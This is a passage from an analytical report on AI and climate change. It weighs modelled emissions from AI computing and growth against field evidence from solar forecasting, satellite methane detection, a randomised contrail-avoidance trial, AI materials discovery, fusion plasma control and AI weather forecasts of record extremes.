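- It helps people adapt, which reduces the harm from a given amount of warming.

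Before any climate policy, emissions in the model follow this formula:

emissions = (1 − share saved by AI applications) × (*a* × ordinary capital + *b* × AI capital)

Capital means buildings, machines and other equipment, and *a* and *b* are the emissions per dollar of each kind. Both fall over time.

Nobody knows how much growth AI will bring, so the researchers ran two cases. In the slow case, AI resembles earlier computers and the internet, and income per person grows by about 2.1% a year, compared with 1.8% in 2100 without AI. In the fast case, AI starts a new industrial revolution and growth reaches 4.1%. Weak climate policy means an average carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises 2.5% a year, to only about $43 in 2100.

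| CO2 in 2100 under weak climate policy (Gt a year) | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions without AI | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Added by growth | +12.8 | +21.2 |
| Added by computing | +9.9 | +40.4 |
| Saved by applications | −8.3 | −12.3 |
| Emissions with AI | 76.2 | 111.1 |

The planet would be 3.4°C warmer in 2100 without AI, 3.5°C warmer in the slow case and 4.2°C warmer in the fast case.

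This result is partly due to a limit the researchers set. They capped the savings from AI applications at 10%, which both cases roughly reach, but put no similar cap on growth or computing. They chose 10% after surveying published estimates. That is reasonable for today's applications, but the estimates are little help in predicting later ones. The researchers also calculated that for AI to add no emissions overall, applications would have to cut the world's emissions per unit of output by about 28% in the slow case and 90% in the fast one. Stern and colleagues expect savings in 2035 equal to between 6% and 10% of the world's 2024 emissions.

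The model also leaves out the benefit Altman and Huang hope for most, because AI never lowers the cost of replacing fossil fuels in it, even when AI doubles the economy's growth rate. People inventive enough to make the economy grow that fast would probably invent cheaper clean energy too. The fast case is therefore best read as a warning about growth without clean technology or climate policy, and the 0.8°C is not a forecast of the effect a very capable AI would have.

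### Why the computing emissions are so high

Ye and colleagues project that computing will emit 9.9 Gt a year in 2100 in the slow case and 40.4 Gt in the fast case, while the IEA expects 0.35 Gt from all data centres in 2035. Much of the gap comes from the different dates, but the methods also differ.

The IEA counts emissions from electricity, while Ye and colleagues add those from making the equipment, which can be large. For 2020, their survey of earlier work lists one IEA estimate of 123 Mt for electricity alone and another of 330 Mt that includes manufacturing, although the larger figure also covers data networks. They chose 220 Mt as their starting point.

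They then divided the 220 Mt by their estimate of the world's AI capital in 2020, $0.95 trillion, to get 0.23 kg of CO2 per dollar. But the 220 Mt came from all data centres, which in 2020 mostly handled email, video and business software, while the $0.95 trillion comes from investment in AI. Most of the 0.23 kg therefore had little to do with AI.

After that, emissions depend on how much is invested in AI. In the researchers' calibration, AI capital grows to $51.5 trillion by 2050, about 54 times its 2020 level. They assume that it loses 10% of its value each year, so keeping it at that level would cost more than $5 trillion a year, around seven times what the largest technology companies are likely to invest in 2026. The model includes no shortages of chips, turbines or grid connections to slow this growth, whereas the IEA expects such shortages to limit growth in the next few years.

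The researchers assume that emissions per dollar of AI capital fall faster than those of the rest of the economy until 2050, and at the same rate afterwards. But most of a data centre's running emissions come from electricity, which countries already know how to clean up, so there is no obvious reason for the faster fall to end in 2050. The estimates of emissions from computing are therefore likely to be too high if countries clean up their power stations.

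### Growth and climate policy

In the model, AI-driven growth would add to warming even if computing emissions were much lower. In the slow case, AI makes output per person about 14% higher by 2100, before counting climate damage, and growth alone raises emissions by 21%. Emissions rise faster than output because they depend on the amount of equipment, which automation increases.

The IEA expects energy demand to rise more slowly than output because much of the growth will be in services. Britain's history partly supports this view. Its emissions have roughly halved since 1990 while its economy has grown by about 80%, though it now imports more goods whose emissions are counted in other countries. Britain also closed its coal plants, and a shift to services alone would not have made its economy so much cleaner.

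Sterman reached a result between these two with En-ROADS, a climate simulator that lets users change policies and see the effect on temperature. Its developers added data centres and AI in July (Climate Interactive, *New in En‑ROADS*, 2026). According to MIT Sloan, if AI eventually made the world economy 25% larger, warming in 2100 would rise from 3.3°C to 3.6°C. At 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 Gt of CO2, the extra 0.3°C corresponds to nearly 670 Gt. By comparison, data centres that emitted 0.35 Gt every year until 2100 would emit about 26 Gt in total.

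In the simulator, cutting the energy AI needs for a given task to a quarter would also barely reduce warming without new climate policy. MIT Sloan attributes this to direct rebound, in which people use more AI because it has become more efficient. A simpler reason is that, at the IEA's level of emissions, data centres would cause only about 0.01°C of warming by 2100, so making them more efficient could not prevent much more than that.

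Climate policy has a far larger effect. In Ye and colleagues' model, the planner can set the carbon tax that makes people best off overall. In the slow case, the best tax is about $53 a tonne in 2025 and $291 in 2100, and it lowers peak warming this century from 3.5°C to 2.8°C. In the fast case, the best tax lowers the peak from 4.2°C to 3.3°C. Without AI, the best tax would hold the peak to 2.6°C, so AI still adds 0.2°C in the slow case and 0.7°C in the fast one.

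The tax therefore does not remove AI's extra warming, partly because the planner tolerates more warming when AI helps people adapt to it. But it greatly reduces the economic losses from the warming. Under weak policy, climate losses cancel about a fifth of AI's economic benefit in the slow case and a quarter in the fast case. With the best tax, they cancel less than 4% and just over 1%, respectively.

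The best tax also depends heavily on how much harm warming does. In DICE, 3°C of warming reduces output by about 3%, a figure many climate economists consider too low. When the researchers assumed instead that warming slows economic growth year after year, the best tax held peak warming to 1.8°C in the slow case and 2.0°C in the fast one. With this greater harm and weak policy, climate losses in the slow case would slightly exceed all the benefits of AI.

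### How soon AI would have to pay back its emissions

These models are used to predict what AI will do, but it is easier to work out how much it would have to do to offset data-centre emissions. AI could offset one year of these emissions at the 2035 level by bringing the whole decline to net zero forward by less than four days. Offsetting ten years of them would mean bringing it forward by about five weeks.

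| Emissions to repay | Each year | Over ten years | Decline must come sooner by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres, IEA figure for 2035 | 0.35 Gt | 3.5 Gt | 5 weeks |
| The same, plus growth that adds 1% to fuel emissions | 0.70 Gt | 7 Gt | 10 weeks |
| Data centres, highest figure from Stern and colleagues | 1.6 Gt | 16 Gt | 5½ months |
| IEA figure, plus growth that adds 4% to fuel emissions | 1.75 Gt | 17.5 Gt | 6 months |

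Even six months is a modest target for a technology that might help invent better batteries or cheaper carbon removal. But the calculation doesn't show that AI will reach it, and several things make that harder than it looks.

For five weeks to be enough, AI has to speed up the whole decline in emissions, including those from steel, cement, aircraft and farming. If it sped up only the power sector, which emits about 15 GtCO2e a year, it would have to bring the decline forward by twelve weeks to offset the same 3.5 Gt. Data centres will also keep emitting after ten years unless their power becomes clean, and so will any gas plants that companies build to supply them. The last row of the table allows for ten years of extra growth, but the economy would stay richer for much longer.

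AI's emissions also come before its savings. Sterman and Turliuk call this a carbon debt, and warn that the extra warming and damage will persist for decades to millennia even if AI eventually repays it. For temperature, this seems too strong if later savings match all the earlier emissions, because warming depends on total emissions and would end up close to what it would have been without AI. The warning does apply if "repaid" means only that yearly savings have caught up with yearly emissions, because the earlier emissions then remain in the total. Some damage, such as the loss of a species during the warmer years, would be permanent in either case. But the temporary warming from ten years of data-centre emissions would be tiny.

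A larger problem is that nobody could tell whether AI had met the target. Estimates of the world's fossil CO2 emissions are uncertain by around 5%, or nearly 2 Gt a year, which is more than five times what data centres are likely to emit in 2035. A saving of 0.35 Gt would be too small to detect in the world total. Nor could anyone tell if AI had helped the world reach net zero in 2060 five weeks earlier than it otherwise would have.

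### What people would need to measure

Global emissions totals won't show whether AI cuts more emissions than it causes, so researchers have to combine smaller measurements. The emissions from computing are the easiest to measure. Operators know how much electricity each data centre uses and what their on-site generators burn, and their suppliers could estimate the emissions from making the chips. The IEA has asked technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically. It would help if the companies also reported how much of that energy went to AI and for which kinds of customers, since the count should include sales to oil producers and advertisers as well as to grid operators.

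Measuring how an AI application affects emissions requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. A landlord with 200 office buildings could install AI control of the cooling in 100 of them, chosen at random, and compare the two groups' electricity bills for several years. The bills would include any rebound, where tenants use up part of the saving by keeping their offices colder because cooling is cheaper. For driverless cars, a city would have to count all travel, including trips people used to make by bus.

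Researchers also need to separate the effect of AI from the effect of the programme it is used in. Christopher Knittel and Samuel Stolper studied a programme that sent households messages urging them to save energy, which cut electricity use by an average of 9 kilowatt-hours per household a month. In their survey, Ye and colleagues list this saving as an effect of AI, but Knittel and Stolper used machine learning to work out which households the programme should target.

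Surveys could cheaply count how many factories, buildings and vehicle fleets use the applications in the IEA's estimate. By 2030, those counts would help people judge whether AI is likely to cut more emissions than it causes. If adoption were heading for less than a quarter of the level in the IEA's widespread case for 2035, the savings would probably not even cover the emissions of data centres.

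The effect of AI-driven growth is the hardest part to measure, because we can't observe the same world without AI. The best substitute is to follow industries and regions that adopt AI at different times and see whether their energy use, including the energy used to make the goods they buy, rises with their output. If energy use rises much less than output, as the IEA expects, AI applications have a fair chance of offsetting the emissions from growth. If it rises as fast as output or faster, as in the model by Ye and colleagues, today's applications could not offset those emissions by the end of the century, even if every company used them.

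## Does AI speed up the invention and use of clean technology?

Any estimate of what AI could save assumes that the tools work outside the laboratory and that people use them. Researchers have field results for three tools: solar forecasts for a power grid, satellite searches for methane leaks, and flight plans that avoid contrails. All three help people run existing equipment better. There is much less evidence that AI will help people invent better batteries or a working fusion plant.

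### Solar forecasts in the control room

Grid operators pay other plants, often gas-fired ones, to stand ready in case clouds cut solar output. Better solar forecasts let operators buy less of this reserve.

Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) now uses Quartz Solar, a tool built by the non-profit Open Climate Fix. It uses live satellite images and weather data to forecast solar output up to 36 hours ahead, with an update every minute, according to NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain*. NESO reports that early in the project, the average error for forecasts up to two hours ahead fell from 650 megawatts to 233. Its *PV Nowcasting* reports a smaller reduction, about 40%, for forecasts up to eight hours ahead.

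The project measured these errors, but the savings are estimates. Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* claims that the tool saves £30 million and 300,000 tonnes of CO2 a year. pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025) repeated the cost figure that November, when the tool had only just gone into use. If a gas plant emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, 300,000 tonnes corresponds to 0.75 TWh of gas power, or about 4–5% of Britain's annual solar output. A forecast generates no power, so the saving would have to come from running fewer gas plants at low, inefficient output and discarding less wind and solar power. NESO could test the claim by comparing the reserve it bought on similar days before and after the change. The effect is plausible, since *Getting Brighter* (2026) found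 that better day-ahead solar forecasts reduced the reserve needed for forecast errors by 30%.

In 2019 Google DeepMind said that machine learning had raised the value of Google's wind power by roughly 20%, a figure that Stern and colleagues cite. But the company compared wind power sold on a schedule with wind power sold without one, so the figure doesn't show how much better machine learning was than an ordinary forecast. It also doesn't show whether emissions fell, because it measures only the power's value in money.

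Forecasts help less when there is more solar power than the grid can use. S&P Global's *CAISO sets wind, solar peak records on increased capacity, favorable weather* (2026) reports that California's grid turned away a record 1.449 TWh of power. Batteries and new power lines would help with that surplus more than a better forecast would.

### Methane leaks seen from space

Methane absorbs light at particular wavelengths, so a satellite that measures sunlight in hundreds of narrow bands can detect a large leak. A standard filter turns the measurements into a map of likely methane. The filter also marks some rocks and roofs as methane, so analysts used to sort the real plumes from the false ones by hand.

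*Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) now uses for the first pass in the search for methane leaks. The system takes the filtered map and an ordinary colour image and outlines each likely plume. The researchers trained it on leaks that at least two analysts had confirmed. They combined five neural networks because a single network often made wrong predictions with high confidence over cities, rivers and mountains, which were rare in its training data.

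They then tried the system on 83 full images from a German satellite whose data it had not trained on. It found 102 leaks, missed 35 and raised 1,302 false alarms. A simple cut-off applied to the filtered map found 116 leaks but raised 20,264 false alarms. Analysts still have to reject about 13 false plumes for each real one, but they can delete all the false plumes in an image with one click.

In its first eleven months at UNEP, the system processed about 25,000 images and helped analysts confirm 2,851 leaks. UNEP sent 834 notices to companies and governments. Růžička and colleagues credit machine learning with "at least one" repair, at an oil field in Libya where wind had blown out a flare and gas was escaping unburned. The operator relit the flare in June 2025 after UNEP's notice.

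UNEP makes a much larger claim for its whole alert programme. According to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), AI lets analysts process 12 to 15 times more data, and repairs have brought a benefit comparable to a year's emissions from almost 24 million cars. That comparison appears to rest on 1.2 million tonnes of methane. Methane has about 80 times the warming effect of CO2 over 20 years, so this equals 96 million tonnes of CO2, or 4 tonnes per car. But according to Baker's *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023* (2026), 41 sources had released the 1.2 million tonnes before they stopped. The benefit is the methane that the repairs prevented, which depends on how long the leaks would otherwise have lasted.

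The main difficulty now is getting people to act on methane leaks, rather than finding them. UNEP (2026) reported in June that it had issued more than 5,000 alerts, and that only 13% of alerts get a response. A response means somebody investigated and sent information back, whether or not anyone repaired the leak. Argentina, Mexico and Brazil responded to every alert in 2025, according to Baker, while the United States, which received the most, responded to 2%. IEA's *Tackling methane emissions would strengthen energy security amid crisis* (2026) found no sign that methane emissions from fossil fuels were falling worldwide.

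### Flight plans that avoid contrails

The American Airlines contrail trial is the best of the three experiments because the researchers assigned flights at random. It ran from January to May 2025, although Beebe's article in Heatmap dates it to 2024. An earlier test on 70 flights reduced contrails by 54%, according to Ritchie's *Technology can cut plane contrails by two-thirds*, but the test was too small to show whether an airline could do this routinely.

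Sankar, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance*, trained a program on satellite images of past contrails. The program uses a weather forecast to estimate the chance that an aircraft will leave a visible contrail in each part of the sky. The researchers multiplied this chance by the average warming from a contrail at that hour, season and latitude, since contrails warm the planet most at night. The airline's planning software then added $50 to a route's cost for each tonne of CO2-equivalent warming and looked for the cheapest route.

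Every two or three weeks, the researchers randomly assigned each route from the United States to Europe to the trial or control group. For trial flights likely to cause a lot of warming, the airline's dispatchers saw a contrail-avoiding plan beside the usual one and could choose either. After the trial, an automated system matched contrails in satellite images to the flights.

| Trial flights | Number | Contrails compared with the 1,172 control flights |
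|---|---|---|
| All flights offered a new plan | 1,232 | 11.6% fewer |
| Dispatcher chose the new plan | 190 | 29.5% fewer |
| Crew also flew it as planned | 112 | 62.0% fewer |

The 11.6% reduction is probably too high. If the 190 flights had 29.5% fewer contrails and the other flights had as many as usual, the reduction for the whole group would be about 4.5%. Chance or differences between routes may explain the rest. The researchers' range, from 2.1% to 20.3%, includes 4.5%. Even that range may be too narrow, because they assigned whole routes at random but analysed the result as if they had assigned each flight separately.

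The 62% figure has a different weakness, because dispatchers may have chosen the new plan mostly on quiet days with easy weather. To check for this, the researchers used the program's own forecast to compare the routes these crews flew with the ordinary plans for the same flights. The expected reduction was 49%, which is still large. They found no clear difference in fuel use, though they could not rule out an increase of about 1%.

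Measuring the warming avoided is harder than counting contrails. In the journal's public discussion of *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (2026), an anonymous referee accepted the contrail count but called the warming results "more or less random", because they relied on averages instead of each day's weather. The researchers replied that they had counted warming only from contrails that satellites had detected. They also added an estimate based on the weather for each flight, which gave an 83% reduction for the flights flown as planned. The referee also doubted that the method would work in crowded airspace, and the researchers left that question to later trials. *Can we achieve significant climate mitigation by optimising only for contrails?* calculates that errors in weather forecasts would make a new route fail to benefit the climate in about 15% of cases.

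Still, the trial lost most of its possible benefit because dispatchers rarely chose the new plans. They told the researchers that they disliked mid-flight climbs and descents and had no time for the plans on busy days. Their screens also showed the areas to avoid only from above, so they could not see why a plan changed altitude. An airline could fix some of this with better software. Waiting for a perfect forecast might be a mistake, because in the simulations in *The Climate Opportunities and Risks of Contrail Avoidance*, starting in 2045 did more harm than starting in 2035 with a system that prevented only a quarter of the warming.

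### How a model proposes a new material

For batteries, solar cells and carbon capture, researchers want AI to find materials that nobody has made. The best-known attempt is GNoME, which Google DeepMind published in 2023. It works in a loop:

1. A program creates candidate crystals, for example by swapping elements in known ones.
2. A neural network takes in the arrangement of the atoms and estimates the crystal's energy.
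3. A slower calculation based on quantum physics checks the most promising candidates.
4. The researchers use those results to train the network further, and the loop starts again.

The energy matters because a crystal tends to break down if its atoms could have a lower energy in some other form. Suppose a candidate has an energy of −2.00 electronvolts per atom, and the lowest-energy mixture of other compounds made from the same elements has −1.97. The candidate is 0.03 lower, so it should be stable. If its energy were −1.95, it would be 0.02 too high and might break down, though not necessarily soon. Diamond, for instance, is slightly less stable than graphite but lasts a very long time.

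GNoME produced 2.2 million candidates and marked about 380,000 as the most stable. Laboratories had already made 736 of them independently, which shows that the method can find real materials. But a chemist can't learn from a crystal's low energy how to make it or whether it is useful. In 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of GNoME's candidates and found little evidence that any were at once new, credible and useful.

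Researchers looking for a sorbent, a material that soaks up CO2, cannot rank candidates by stability alone. The sorbent must also hold CO2 firmly enough to take it from the air, release it without too much heat, and not take up water vapour. In 2023 Meta and the Georgia Institute of Technology published a database of about 38 million calculations on such materials. Chemists who later rechecked some of the strongest candidates reported that these materials did not hold CO2 as the database had indicated.

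### The robot laboratory

A predicted material is useful only once somebody has made it. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, uses robots to make such materials. The robots mix powders, heat them, and shine X-rays through the product. Each crystal scatters X-rays in its own pattern, so software can compare the pattern with the expected one and, if the material is wrong, choose another recipe. In November 2023 the laboratory's researchers reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days, according to Chemistry World.

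Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, checked each result and concluded that none of the materials was new. In some cases, a mixture of known compounds explained the X-ray pattern better than the target did. The most common problem was disorder. A model may predict a crystal in which two metals alternate in fixed positions, when the real material has them scattered randomly over those positions and is already known. Leeman and colleagues thought this applied to two thirds of the claimed successes, and they saw similar cases in the small part of GNoME's database that they examined.

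Gerbrand Ceder, who helps lead the A-Lab, conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality" analysis of the X-ray patterns, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote in *Author Correction* that they had meant the materials were new to the software, "not necessarily new to science". They had rechecked the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, but the other four were uncertain. Helix (2026) dates the correction to January 2026 and quotes a scientist who thinks the push for speed causes many such errors.

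The correction settles the argument about novelty in the critics' favour. It does not fully settle what the robots made, because Leeman and colleagues disputed many of the same identifications. Either way, a robot that can make a requested compound without help is useful, and Ceder remains optimistic. "I don't think people know what's about to hit them," he told Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

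AI also proposes new materials faster than laboratories can try to make them. At A-Lab's rate of 58 attempts in 17 days, a single lab would need about 300 years to try each of GNoME's 380,000 best candidates once.

Some later projects went beyond listing crystals. In 2024 Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory narrowed 32 million candidates for a battery material to 18 in about 80 hours of computing. They made one that replaces much of the lithium with sodium and used it in a small working battery, within about nine months. In January 2025 Microsoft researchers described MatterGen, which designs crystals to have a chosen property instead of filtering a list. They made one of its designs, but a later study of the X-ray data concluded that it was a known, disordered material, the same kind of error found earlier in the A-Lab's results.

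*Commentary on ten selected 2025 papers in AI for Materials Science* (2026) reports that the field matured a good deal in 2025. No widely sold clean technology seems to depend on a material that an AI model proposed, but this is only weak evidence against the method. GNoME, one such model, is only three years old, and even a good battery material would normally still be in testing after that long.

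### Controlling a fusion plasma

In fusion research, AI has improved an existing machine, the tokamak. This is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. If the plasma is hot and dense enough for long enough, hydrogen nuclei fuse and release energy. But the plasma can shift or break up within thousandths of a second, so a controller has to keep adjusting the magnets.

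In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, described a neural network that had learned to control fusion plasma by trial and error in a simulator. It takes in 92 measurements of the magnetic field and the currents and sets the voltage on 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. On a real tokamak in Lausanne, it formed plasmas of several shapes and briefly held two separate plasmas at once. With conventional methods, engineers have to design and tune several controllers for each new shape.

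In 2024 Jaemin Seo and colleagues used a learned controller to prevent the magnetic field in a San Diego tokamak from tearing, one kind of breakdown. Their program used measurements of the plasma to estimate the risk of a tear. It could predict one up to 300 milliseconds ahead, which left time to adjust the heating and the shape of the plasma. In October 2025 DeepMind began working with the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems on SPARC, a tokamak the company was still building.

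These experiments lasted seconds, and a power plant would have to run for months. Better control could help with that and prevent expensive damage, but other obstacles have little to do with control:

- **Fuel.** Most designs use tritium, a rare form of hydrogen. A plant supplying 1 gigawatt of electricity would burn around 150 kg a year, several times the world's civilian stock, so it would have to make its own from lithium. Nobody has yet done this at the scale of a power plant.
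- **Materials.** Fusion releases fast neutrons that weaken the walls. Engineers need a strong source of such neutrons to test materials for years, and Spain is only now building one.
- **Cost.** A plant that works would still have to sell electricity at a price that can compete with solar panels and batteries.

By the end of 2025, no tokamak had released more energy from fusion than it took to heat its plasma. Even perfect control of the plasma would not provide the walls and lithium system, though AI may help design them.

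### Why faster discovery may not mean faster decarbonisation

Suppose a new energy technology takes 20 years to get from idea to wide use, which fits the IEA's account of such timetables, and only three of those years go on discovery. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, it takes 0.3 years, and the total falls to 17.3 years. If discovery took no time at all, the total would still be 17 years. In general:

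total time = the sum of (years for each stage ÷ how many times faster AI makes it)

The table's split of the other 17 years is only illustrative. Its last column assumes that AI also cuts a year each from testing, design and permitting, and shortens construction by a fifth.

| Stage | Now (years) | Only discovery is faster | Other stages are faster too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
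| Testing | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Design | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Permitting | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Construction | 3 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Spread through the market | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **20** | **17.3** | **13.7** |

The modest savings in the later stages add up to 3.6 years, more than the 2.7 years saved by making discovery ten times faster. For a product that will eventually cut emissions by 1 Gt a year, saving all 6.3 years would prevent about 6.3 Gt of emissions, or roughly 0.003°C of warming.

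The evidence that AI speeds up the later stages is strongest for testing. In 2020 Peter Attia and colleagues looked for the fast-charging routine that wears out a battery least. Testing all 224 routines by running every battery to the end of its life would have taken more than 500 days. Their program predicted each battery's lifetime from its first 100 charges and chose which routine to try next, so they finished in 16 days. But the program had learned from records of batteries of the same type. A new chemistry has no such records and may fail in a way that appears only after years of use.

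The fusion controllers show that engineers can try some ideas in a simulator before they use a real machine, but whether this shortens the whole design of a power plant is unknown. There is even less evidence on permitting. In 2025 the Idaho National Laboratory began using a Microsoft tool to draft safety documents for nuclear licences, but as with power lines, a faster draft does not shorten a review or a lawsuit. The power company AES claimed in 2024 that its AI-guided robot could install solar panels in up to half the usual time, though installing panels is only one part of building a solar farm.

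Widespread adoption may be the hardest stage to speed up, as the contrail trial and the methane alerts suggest. According to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*, energy companies lack digital skills and data and worry about cyberattacks, and policies that promote the use of AI in energy cover less than half of the world's energy demand.

Many of the technologies needed for net zero have already been invented. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half of the emissions cuts needed by 2050 would come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. The IEA lowered that share to about 35% in 2023. AI that only invents things would save no time on these technologies, but AI that speeds up testing or manufacturing could.

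The timetable leaves out some ways better discovery could speed up the other stages. A battery material that works with existing factory machines would avoid much of the construction stage, and a very cheap one would spread faster. If a model could screen out materials that age badly, a company might avoid a failed four-year test, which would save more time than making discovery instant. A superintelligence might shorten every stage at once, but today's evidence comes from single steps.

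### What would settle it

A widely sold clean technology would be convincing evidence if its developers could show that AI had brought it to market sooner. They would need dated records of each stage and a fair comparison. One possible comparison is CALF-20, a sorbent for capturing CO2 that chemists at the University of Calgary found without an AI model. It appeared in a patent application in 2014, and in 2023 the chemical company BASF announced that it could make several hundred tonnes of the sorbent a year. If an AI-designed sorbent did the same job and went from patent to that scale in four years instead of about nine, the difference would be hard to dismiss, though one success could still be luck.

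Researchers can get a partial answer sooner. A battery company could test 50 materials chosen by a model and 50 chosen by its chemists, without telling the testers which are which, and count how many from each group survive the same ageing tests. If the model's choices survived more often, the company would have good reason to expect a shorter timetable. An airline could repeat the contrail trial with the new plan as the default, so that dispatchers had to opt out instead of opting in.

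## Can people check answers they could not have produced?

Nobody at an airline could work out a contrail-avoiding route by hand, but people can check satellite pictures to see whether the route worked. If they could check every answer this way, they could safely use a machine far more capable than themselves. They can do this for some climate questions, but for others a wrong answer might go unnoticed for decades.

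### Why checking can be easier than finding

The number 10,403 is the product of two primes. Finding them by trying 2, 3, 5, 7 and each later prime in turn takes 26 divisions, but confirming that they are 101 and 103 takes only one multiplication. The gap grows with the size of the number. In 2020 a team of researchers factored a 250-digit number, using about as much computing as one processor core could do in 2,700 years. A laptop can check their answer in a fraction of a second, and its owner doesn't need to know how they found it.

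Other claims are harder to check. Suppose an AI chooses which of 30 power plants a grid operator should run for the next hour. The operator can add up the plants' output and see whether it meets demand. But checking a claim that this schedule is the cheapest means ruling out more than a billion other combinations. The operator's software can partly get round this by calculating a cost that no combination could beat, though many problems have no such shortcut. If that cost is €1.00 million and the AI's schedule costs €1.01 million, the schedule is at most about 1% more expensive than the best one.

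A long argument is also slow to check, because one wrong line can invalidate it and the reader has to check every line. Nobody living today can confirm by observation that stored CO2 will stay underground for a thousand years.

### Climate proposals and the tests they allow

| Proposal | How people can check it | Time to a clear result | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A battery material | Laboratory tests, then trial products | Months to years | Wasted research, or a recall if the material ages badly |
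| A grid schedule | Simulation, then operation | Hours | Higher bills, or a blackout |
| A climate projection | Comparison with the past, then waiting | Decades | Sea walls and reservoirs of the wrong size |
| Solar geoengineering | Models, volcanic eruptions and small trials | Years after full-scale use begins | Changed rainfall in many countries |
| A national energy policy | Comparison with countries that differ from it | Years to decades | Lost money and jobs, and extra emissions |

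A simulation can reveal only the kinds of failure its designers thought to include. In April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power after a voltage surge spread through the grid, the first European blackout of that kind. Although AI did not cause it, the blackout shows how expensive a scheduling error could be. Spain's main business federation estimated the damage at about €1.6 billion.

People can test an old climate projection against the temperatures recorded since, as Hausfather and colleagues did with projections from as early as 1970. But an engineer choosing the height of a sea wall this year cannot wait until 2070 to learn which projection was right.

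The closest thing to a test of solar geoengineering is a volcanic eruption. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, its particles cooled the planet by about 0.5°C for a year or so and then fell out of the air. A layer that people renewed for decades might affect rainfall differently. If a drought followed, the affected country would struggle to show whether the particles had caused it, because droughts also happen without them.

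Economists can sometimes estimate what would have happened in a country without a national policy. Britain began taxing the carbon in power-station fuel in 2013. The economist Marion Leroutier combined data from other European countries into a composite whose power emissions had followed the same path as Britain's before the tax. The comparison suggested that the tax had cut the sector's emissions by 20% to 26% a year on average up to 2017. This method works for a single measure with a clear starting date, and only after it has been in force for several years. It would work badly for an AI's plan to rebuild a whole energy system.

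### How an AI model learns the weather

Weather models are a good case to study because people can check their forecasts within days, while similar models make climate projections that nobody can check for decades.

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a detailed reconstruction of past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made it by combining observations with a physics-based model. In a typical design, a neural network takes in the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state six hours later. A training program compares the prediction with ERA5, adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over decades of weather. For a ten-day forecast, the network makes 40 predictions in a row, each starting from the previous one.

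A physics-based weather model solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, which takes a supercomputer. An AI model can produce a forecast in minutes on one graphics chip. But most AI models still start from a complete picture of the current atmosphere that a physics-based system builds from scattered observations.

Researchers score a weather model by comparing its forecasts with what happened in years kept out of its training data. The usual score is the square root of the average squared error. AI models now often beat physics-based ones on this score. But the score is an average over all weather, and record heatwaves are so rare that they hardly affect it.

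### Who forecasts record heat better

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three leading AI models, and versions of two of them adapted for daily forecasting, with HRES, ECMWF's most detailed single forecast. It uses only records, taking every case on land in 2018 and 2020 that was hotter, colder or windier than anything at the same place and in the same month between 1979 and 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points.

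Most of the AI models did better than HRES on ordinary weather, but HRES did better on all three kinds of record at nearly every lead time. The AI forecasts were usually too mild, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the previous record. It was as if the forecasts could not go far beyond the most extreme value in the models' training data. This looks like the failure Zittrain feared, in which an unexplained answer stops working once conditions change.

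Part of the difference, however, comes from the kind of forecast these AI models make. Suppose there is a 70% chance that tomorrow's high will be 38°C and a 30% chance that it will be 42°C, and the local record is 40°C. A network trained to minimize squared error will forecast the average, 39.2°C, and so will not predict a record. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it will sometimes predict 42°C.

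The result also depends on which score researchers use. If they count only the days on which a record occurred, a forecaster who predicts a record every day will look very good. Zhang and colleagues therefore added tests that also counted false alarms, and HRES still did best. But in October 2026, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with three AI models on five scores. HRES tended to do best when only observed records counted, while the AI models generally did better on scores that also penalised false alarms. The AI models missed more records than HRES but raised fewer false alarms.

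Which kind of score is right depends on who uses the forecast. A city that opens cooling centres after a false alarm loses some money, but people may die if it misses a heatwave, so it might reasonably prefer HRES. A factory that has to stop work at every warning might prefer the AI.

One way to avoid the problem with averages is to compare ensembles, sets of forecasts that show how likely each outcome is. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022 from two AI systems developed at Google, which produced 56 and 64 forecasts at a time, with those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50. Their main score for predicting whether a record would occur was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if a record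 occurs and 0 if it does not.

| Forecasts of record heat in 2022 | Improvement in Brier score over the physics ensemble, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | – | 39–45% |
| Physics ensemble after statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext2 (AI) | 24% | 9–17% |

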